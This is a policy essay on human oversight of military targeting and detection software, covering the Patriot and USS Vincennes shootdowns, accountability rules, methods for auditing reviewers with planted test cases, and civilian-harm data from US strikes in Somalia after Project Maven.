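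The Army also had warnings before the war. Hawley says a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but this information was never included in operator training or tactics. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly weapon.

Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 comparison of the two services, note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, so the machine did not act alone. That person had the authority to refuse but had learned to accept the computer's label as correct.

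### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes. The crew first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing instruction. An operator then selected it on his console to read its IFF code. But the IFF reader didn't follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed pointed at the area around the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced that the aircraft was an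 F-14 fighter, and a colleague put that label on the large display in front of the captain.

One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, and nobody else in the room questioned the label.

In the last minute or so, the sailor responsible for air tracks reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer who advised the captain had the correct altitude on his console but didn't look at it. He later said he passed the report on because he had "no reason to doubt" people he had found reliable. The large display couldn't show altitude in real time, so the captain couldn't see the contradiction from where he sat.

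Medical officers who studied the crew thought the mistake might be due to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously misinterprets new data to fit that belief. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone settled the question. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label did more damage than either the false altitude or the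 F-14 label, because only proof that the aircraft was harmless could have removed it, and the captain had less than five minutes to find any.

Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft near the *Vincennes* was climbing steadily and sending a code that civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can send that code too, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The inquiry therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise the information. The *Vincennes* is a case of people misreading or ignoring correct data. It is a weaker example of algorithm aversion, because the system had not identified the aircraft as civilian or military, so the crew had no such judgement to reject.

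### How the two services differed

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the normal mode | Several sailors work on identifying a track, even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that identification equipment may be faulty |
| What went wrong | Crews accepted a wrong label | Crew members trusted each other's reports over correct data |

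Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. They conclude that organisations can use very similar machines in very different ways and that neither approach removes the risk.

That conclusion seems right, but the comparison can't show which approach is safer because it rests on two shootdowns by one service and one by the other, 15 years apart, when the services faced different threats. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it can't show what that crew had learned.

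The manual also warns sailors that IFF may malfunction, then tells them that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". So a sailor could be properly sceptical of the equipment and still have to treat a friendly aircraft as hostile. Under a similar rule for Patriot crews, the lack of an IFF reply counted towards classifying a track as a missile. Both services taught people how far to trust the machine, but their rules made firing more likely when doubt about a contact remained.

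A ship's captain can defend such a rule because waiting for certainty could get the whole crew killed. The same rule would be much harder to defend in a strike cell attacking a building, because the building poses no threat during the hour it takes to get a new photograph.

### Who can pause an action

Both systems let an operator halt an automatic engagement. A pause alone might have saved the Tornado, because it was about to change course. The captain of the *Vincennes* had planned to fire at 20 miles, but he waited until about 10 miles because the airliner was giving off no radar signals that would confirm an attack. The delay gave the crew time to find their mistake, but they used it to repeat warnings that the airliner's pilots probably never heard.

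He had also told his superior, the commander of US naval forces in the Gulf, that he meant to fire. The superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The superior had no usable live data link and could not verify what the ship reported. He relied on the same wrong label and on his confidence in the captain and in Aegis, so his approval was not an independent check.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had better evidence. Its captain had judged the aircraft no threat, partly from its course and its lack of radar signals, and turned his attention elsewhere. The *Vincennes* had just taken tactical control of the *Sides*. A rule requiring the captain of the *Vincennes* to ask a second ship for its own reading before firing might have helped more than permission from a headquarters that couldn't see the aircraft.

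The captain also used what the inquiry calls "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own authority and the commander steps in only to stop them. This frees a commander to deal with the most urgent threat, which that morning was the gunboats. But a commander can veto an action only if he knows it is wrong, and the captain was relying on his subordinates to tell him.

In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory human checkpoints whenever an action crosses a defined escalation threshold, with logs that others can audit. A command could go further by letting any reviewer pause a planned strike but allowing only the commander to resume it.

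Such a rule would also delay sound targets. Suppose seven people check each target, and each independently pauses 5% of the sound ones by mistake. About 30% of sound targets would then be paused at least once. A command could limit these delays by asking whoever pauses a target to state a specific doubt that can be resolved, such as "no image since the wall appeared", and by giving someone a deadline to resolve it. On a coast-guard watch floor, a pause should hold up a boarding but should not stop a rescue boat from launching.

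### The cost of saying no

A right to refuse is of little use if refusing is riskier for the reviewer than agreeing. The extra paperwork for an override discourages refusal, and the way a service treats its people after an error can discourage it much more.

The year before the *Vincennes* incident, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark*, which had not fired at the approaching aircraft, and killed 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the *Stark*'s captain, and new rules of engagement stressed that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The *Vincennes* inquiry lists the *Stark* among the reasons for the decision to shoot. Nobody on the *Vincennes* received a lasting punishment. The two cases differ in many ways, but a captain in the Gulf could easily have learned from them that holding fire was the greater danger to his career as well as to his ship.

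A command could offset this incentive by protecting a reviewer who pauses a strike in good faith, even if the target turns out to be genuine.

### Who answers for an error

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence in the shootdown of the Tornado and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". After the *Vincennes* shootdown, General Crist gave the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Admiral Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary agreed.

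In early coverage, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that blame fell on the operators and not on Aegis. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary had announced changes to the ships' displays as well as psychological testing for operators. The inquiry also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large display and making the IFF reader follow the selected aircraft. Those recommendations treat the consoles' designers as partly responsible for the mistakes.

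Hawley makes the same case about Patriot more directly. He warns against blaming the operators too much, because their failings went back to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He says the crews had in one sense done what the Army taught them to do. That is a good reason not to punish them, but it doesn't justify holding nobody accountable. The official findings on these shootdowns cover the causes much more fully than the question of which senior officer should have prevented them.

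Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates the target or recommends force. They would also require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage and keep logs that people can read. Naming one person would stop responsibility from being spread across a dozen approvals. But if that person has only a one-page summary and two minutes to decide, the rule will mainly identify someone to punish. A fair rule would let the named person demand the underlying evidence and delay the action until it arrived.

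The record would also need to name anyone who sets the alert threshold, chooses automatic mode as the default or accepts a system with known faults. Their decisions affect thousands of cues, and a record of engagements alone would leave them out.

### What the rules require

No single rule governs the human check on military decision support. The main ones differ in legal force and in what they cover.

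| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of precautions in attack | Binding law of war | Yes, when someone uses it to plan or decide on an attack |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Mostly not |
| Political Declaration on military AI | A political commitment | Yes |
| UN expert group's text | A negotiating text | No, it concerns autonomous weapons |
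| UK defence AI policy | Binding within the Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law that does not yet apply | Not for military use, but possibly for border surveillance |

The duty to take precautions is the most important of these rules. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The protocol binds the United Kingdom. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

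"Feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, so a team with three days must do more checking than a crew with one minute. The duty sets no minimum time for a check and doesn't mention software, so lawyers can disagree about whether a 20-second review is enough. A command that caused its own shortage of time by demanding more targets than its staff could examine would have a weak claim that nothing more was feasible. Because the duty applies to planners as well as commanders, an analyst can't leave all the verification to whoever signs last.

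Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, both of which would have helped in 2003.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the directive does not extend to decision support, which is the natural reading for a stand-alone platform such as Maven. But the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that cue potential targets to an operator or help to prioritise them. The same ranking function could therefore fall under the directive when it is built into a missile battery and outside it when it runs in a separate planning tool, even though nothing about the reviewer's task explains the difference.

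The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on endorsing states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Training the people who approve its use is valuable because a commander who has never seen the software fail may be easier to mislead than an analyst who works with it daily. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify how a state should show that its training works.

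The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has been negotiating a "rolling text", a draft that changes from session to session. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that this text also refers to automation bias, which shows how far the concept has spread among diplomats. The text wouldn't oblige anyone to change how a strike cell checks a ranked list, because the group deals with weapons that select and attack targets.

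British policy covers all defence AI. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and clearly defined means of human control throughout their life. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, turns these principles into duties for the people who build, buy and use such systems. The principles let the right amount of human involvement vary with context, so much of their effect depends on each command's own procedures.

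British targeting also separates legal from policy advice, which a busy cell might merge. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, the legal adviser considers whether forces could strike lawfully, while the policy adviser considers whether they should. Software that estimates civilian harm may help with the legal question, but it is less useful for the policy question when, for example, killing a commander would wreck secret ceasefire talks.

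### The EU AI Act at the border

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements for human oversight. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

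The Act excludes systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on the organisation using it. This matters for coast guards because several in Europe belong to the armed forces but spend much of their time on rescue, fisheries and border control. A military detector could lose the exclusion if a coast guard used it for border control.

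Even then, the system would have to count as high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in migration and border control, and AI that assesses the risk posed by someone entering the EU. A drone camera that picks out people in a dinghy could plausibly fall under the first category. Software that flags a cargo ship for switching off its AIS probably wouldn't, because it detects vessels rather than people. The classification is less clear for a tool that flags boats likely to be carrying migrants, and courts or regulators may have to decide.

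These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, so a coast guard buying software now may have to meet them during the contract.

Article 14 is weak where it requires awareness of automation bias, because such awareness reduced commission errors but not omissions in Skitka's crew experiment. The powers to disregard the output and stop the system are more substantial, if the person on duty has the time and evidence to use them.

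### AI-assisted intelligence in the United States

The United States reportedly has no common standard for verifying intelligence that analysts produce with AI. The existing directives on sourcing and analysis don't specify who must open the original documents when a chatbot wrote the draft, or whether anyone may release the report before that happens. Individual agencies may have stricter internal rules, some of them classified.

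The lack of a shared rule matters most when a report moves between agencies. If one agency traces every claim to its source and another only asks the analyst to read the draft, the recipient can't tell which check a report has had. A short, shared minimum standard could require a named person to verify every claim on which an operation depends, and let anyone who receives the report hold the operation until that person's name appears on it.

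### Is a human in the loop enough?

Officials often respond to worries about military AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This response has some merit, because a person can notice what the designers didn't foresee and, unlike software, can answer to a court or a superior. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board asked for more human control.

But there was a person between the software and the missile in the Tornado case too, and people made the fatal mistakes on the *Vincennes*. Kahn argues that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, and that human control isn't always desirable. When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, its pilot has instructions to keep off the control stick because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. But a carrier launch is a narrow, repeated task, so it is a weaker guide to choosing a target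 in a city, which is neither.

Others object that the arrangement puts blame on people who have no real control. For example, in Britain's Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues describe, a faulty accounting system that didn't use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty. In the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases, by contrast, the people at the consoles were not formally punished. Both outcomes leave no one responsible for the underlying fault.

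ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI weapons, takes the objection further. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system, so the main risks come from design rather than operators. It therefore calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The argument is persuasive for the person on shift, who can't redesign a display. It is less true of the command, which can change training, defaults and staffing at any time and can press for better software, as Central Command did with Maven after the strike on the school in Minab. Drawing on decades of work with Patriot, Hawley wrote for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, that the human side of automation is often the hardest to resolve. This suggests that certification before delivery wouldn't be enough either.

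Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what the system produces, which is a more useful test than whether a person is present. The people who fired on the Tornado could allow the engagement or override it, which made them look responsible, but they lacked most of what they needed to use those powers well. Nobody had taught them when the label was likely to be wrong, so they couldn't properly understand it, and poor communications left them little with which to challenge it.

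The War on the Rocks essay accepts that existing reviews can't keep up with AI-driven targeting but argues for redesigning oversight instead of giving it up. It calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That assumes decisions are made one at a time. If 20 teams worked in parallel, they would have almost 29 minutes per decision, so the shortage of time depends partly on how many qualified people a command is willing to employ. The essay proposes having AI routinely challenge each recommendation, but it offers no test of whether this works.

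A commander can fairly hold a reviewer responsible for ignoring a recent photograph that was on the screen. But if the photograph was in a database the reviewer couldn't open, or the quota left no time to look at it, whoever arranged the work that way is responsible.

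## How a command can tell whether its review works

A command needs a record of the check to find out whether a reviewer ignored a photograph or could never open it. The acceptance rate, the share of cues that reviewers approve, is often the easiest figure to collect, but a command can learn almost nothing from it alone about how well reviewers check.

### Why an acceptance rate proves little

Suppose 90 of 100 cues are right and reviewers accept 98. At least eight of the accepted cues must be wrong. If both rejections were correct, the review raised the share of right cues only from 90% to about 92%. If both rejected cues were right, all ten errors got through and the review slightly lowered that share.

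A lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better review. If ten of 100 cues are wrong, reviewers who accept 90 may have caught all ten errors, or they may have rejected ten good cues and accepted every error. A commander who demands more rejections could get them from reviewers who reject ten cues at random, which on average catches one error and loses nine good cues.

A command can measure how often reviewers accept wrong cues and reject right ones only if it knows which cues were right. To find out, it can wait for real outcomes or plant cases whose answers it already knows.

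### What to log

| Record | What the command can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The cue as the reviewer saw it, with the versions of the model, data and threshold | Whether errors began with an update |
| The evidence the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer had seen the image that contradicted the cue |
| Time spent | When in a shift the checks get shorter |
| First and final judgement | How often the software's answer turned a right judgement into a wrong one |
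| Reasons for the decision | Whether reviewers use facts from outside the software |
| Later outcome, with its source and date | How many accepted and rejected cues were right |

The log needs to record the model version. The Pentagon replaced the language models in Maven during 2026, so an error rate averaged over the year would mix results from several systems. The log also needs a copy of the cue as the reviewer saw it. If it only links to the database record and someone later corrects that record, the reviewer will seem to have approved something they never saw.

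Review time is the easiest of these measures to misread. A file can stay open while the reviewer takes a phone call, and if supervisors start praising long checks, reviewers will leave more files open.

A reviewer's first judgement is useful only if the reviewer records it before the software's answer appears. The command also needs to record what happened after reviewers rejected a cue, or it will never discover when they rejected good advice.

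### Planted cases at airports

Airports have long measured how well screeners find rare threats by using threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners otherwise get little feedback, because real threats are rare.

A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the planted item. If it didn't, staff search the bag. The system records each planted item as found or missed, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

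In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The items appeared in 2.9% of bags. Screeners' scores on them predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted cases measure how well people detect real ones, although an earlier study had found a modest link in one set of data and none in another.

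Scoring one person takes many cases. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the items weren't too easy. That is enough to sort people into rough groups, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. If a test becomes k times as long, its reliability r changes to:

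new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted cases, and reaching 0.9 about 390. A reviewer who handles 250 cues a shift, 3% of them planted, would see 390 planted cases in 52 shifts. At the same rate, a watchstander who checks 20 alerts a shift would need 650 shifts, so a small watch should pool its results and score the team as a whole.

Pooled scores can also show when a team performs worst. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to find a smaller share of planted items after ten minutes.

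A command using the airport method would have to change the planted cases. The airport's X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so its screeners searched the bags themselves, while a military reviewer also judges a machine's answer. The planted cases should include a wrong label on a real image, to test for commission errors, and a real vessel that the software has been set to leave unflagged, to test for omissions. They should also include correct cues, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

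### How planting changes the reviewers

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In experiments described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Someone reviewing an accurate system is also looking for something rare, the software's mistakes.

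Planting errors makes them less rare, which can improve the review as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens with feedback, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. Most or all of this extra benefit came without more false alarms, which stayed below 2.2%.

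The improvement didn't carry over well to other targets. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most at finding the letter that the added screens showed more often. Eye tracking suggested that they were looking for that letter's features, not inspecting more of the screen.

A strike cell that tests its reviewers with planted errors, mostly mislabelled vehicles, may get better at catching those and no better at noticing that a barracks has become a school. Its score will also overstate how well reviewers did before the planting began, because they now meet errors more often. If 1% of real cues are wrong and the command adds planted errors equal to 3% of the workload, reviewers meet errors about four times as often as before. The benefit may fade if the planting stops.

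Planted test images also need to look real. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of planted images looked unrealistic or had visible flaws. If reviewers can recognise a fake by its edges, a high score shows only that they can spot fakes. Old cases that the command has since resolved would be harder to recognise as tests if they were shown with their original images and labels.

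### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 planted errors. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%, because people who miss 5% of errors have a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). With n planted errors and no misses, the upper limit p at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the answer is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Planted errors, none missed | True miss rate could still be |
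|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among the 60 raises the limit to almost 8%. If 250 of a shift's 5,000 cues are wrong, a review that misses 5% of errors would let 12 or 13 through.

The top row matters when a command wants results for each kind of error. If the 60 cases consist of ten each of six kinds, the miss rate on any one kind could still be as high as 26% after a perfect score. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones and that reviewers judge each independently. A test made up of sixty versions of the same mislabelled lorry would mainly measure whether reviewers can recognise that lorry.

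### Planting cases in live operations

The greatest danger is that a planted target reaches someone who can fire at it. The software should therefore hold every planted case at the review screen, whichever button the reviewer presses, and reveal it as soon as the reviewer has answered. The block needs to be technical because a colleague assigned to intercept the fake may be on another call. After the reveal, the reviewer should check the real image again without the planted item, as airport screeners do.

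A planted intelligence report needs even tighter limits, because a copy in a shared database could start circular reporting. The report should be kept only in the review system, with the correct answer stored beside it.

Planting test cases takes little time if they are spread out. Adding 150 to a 5,000-cue shift would give the 20 reviewers in the earlier example about five seconds less for each real cue. Even so, someone should be able to switch planting off during a surge.

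A rescue watch should be more cautious, because a watchstander who knows that some distress alerts are fake may hesitate over a strange one that is real, which is a greater risk there than the five seconds. It would be safer to replay old alerts at a separate desk while a fully staffed watch handles live traffic. People who know they are being tested will probably try harder, so the result should count as a best case. If a command does plant fake cues in live work, it needs a firm rule that reviewers treat every cue as real until the system reveals otherwise.

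### Auditing what the system did not flag

Planted cases test how reviewers handle errors that somebody anticipated. To look for errors nobody expected, the command has to fully check a random sample of unflagged cases.

An audit that finds no missed ships can be weak evidence that the software misses few. In the earlier example, software flags 9 of the 10 ships that matter each day and leaves about 1,890 tracks unflagged. Suppose auditors check 300 random unflagged tracks and find no missed ship. The share of missed ships among unflagged tracks could still be 1%, or about 19 a day. The software would then find only 9 of the 28 ships that matter, a sensitivity of 32%, and the auditors could not tell it from software that finds 90%.

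Auditors can do better by checking more of the tracks just below the alert threshold, where missed ships are more likely, and a smaller random share of the rest. They then have to weight the results, or the extra checks near the threshold will make misses seem more common than they are.

A command can also use ships found by other means to estimate how many the software detects. Suppose patrols sent out without the software's alerts catch 40 vessels fishing illegally, and the software had flagged 30 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is then 75%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 86%. This estimate is unreliable if patrols mostly find conspicuous vessels that the software also detects easily.

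For planned strikes, the equivalent is to pick target folders at random from those without a warning and check them against new images. Such an audit, done before Central Command's staff planned the first day's attack on Iran, could have shown how far they could rely on the absence of a warning.

### Why outcomes are hard to learn

A strike can destroy the evidence of whether it was justified. In April 2018, a US task force watched live video of a pickup truck in Somalia, then attacked it. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the task force mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for one adult man and never knew how many people it had killed.

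The official record can also stay wrong for months. Hiiraan Online reported that in 2019 US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said none of its air strikes had caused civilian casualties, and that its assessments used intelligence methods unavailable to outsiders. On 5 April that year, it acknowledged at least two civilian casualties from an April 2018 strike, according to PRI (2019). A log based on the initial assessment would have listed that target as correct for about a year.

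A command that scores a detector only on whether it finds vehicles would count a detection as a success whoever was inside, even if it led to a disputed killing. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes such a killing during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The surviving passenger said he and the two friends who died were farm labourers. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

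Many cases stay unresolved. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, AFRICOM confirmed strikes near Jamaame in southern Somalia on 14 and 15 November 2025, but said the evidence did not meet its standard for linking them to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. A UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 civilian deaths there over the following three days, but ground fighting also took place, so its figures can't show who was responsible for each death.

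The log should mark a cue's outcome as unknown when no later evidence shows whether the cue was right. Suppose reviewers accept 100 cues, and later evidence shows that 38 were right and two were wrong. Then 95% of the 40 resolved cues were right, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 38% to 98%, because the outcomes of the other 60 are unknown.

If crews at sea board only the vessels that the software flags, the command never learns what the others were carrying. It could send an aircraft to photograph a few randomly chosen vessels, which is less intrusive than boarding them, but a photograph won't reveal drugs in the hold.

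Secrecy keeps outsiders from filling these gaps. AFRICOM, citing operational security, stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that its strikes then reached a record number. AFRICOM's commander at the time, General Michael Langley, said it was still "very transparent" and that anyone could report civilian harm on its website, according to Capital FM's *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns* (2025). But the website is of limited use in parts of rural Somalia, where the armed group al-Shabaab often forces the phone company to suspend service.

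Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US forces killed 91 to 167 civilians there from 2007 to 2025, while the US military had confirmed five.

### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi used Airwars's records to compare the two years before with the two years after. Airwars compiles these records from military statements, news reports, social media and documents obtained under freedom-of-information law (The Intercept, 2020). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the last row is derived from them.

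| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from the higher number of deaths per strike.

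The higher death toll per strike is less certain than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, and a few very deadly strikes can greatly change the average number of deaths.

The rules for strikes also changed in early 2017, when the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that targets previously had to pose a threat to the United States, and that attacks now needed less vetting by other agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths, even without AI. They took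 effect months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules.

It can also be hard to establish which country carried out a strike. A press article archived by News Sniffer cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 had US support. The analysis attributed 42 of the 57 civilian casualties to Kenyan forces. If Airwars attributed even a few strikes to the wrong country, the small "before" total would change noticeably.

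No one outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Special operators in Somalia reportedly disconnected the early software for a time, so it may have played no part in many of the strikes. Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain, but Shabibi doesn't say that this figure applies to Somalia, where their training footage came from.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The published article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

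The analysis can't show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi doesn't claim it does. He writes that the lack of disclosure makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. Maven may have contributed by helping forces find more targets, one of its purposes, even if it made no individual strike less accurate. The figures also don't rule out a protective effect, since civilian deaths might have risen further without Maven.

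A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, carried out in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon may be unable to run this test because it may not be able to tell which strikes used AI. In March 2026, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI, according to Airwars (2026). The statement followed an investigation into the killing of a student in Iraq. A US official had described the strikes that killed the student as AI-assisted.
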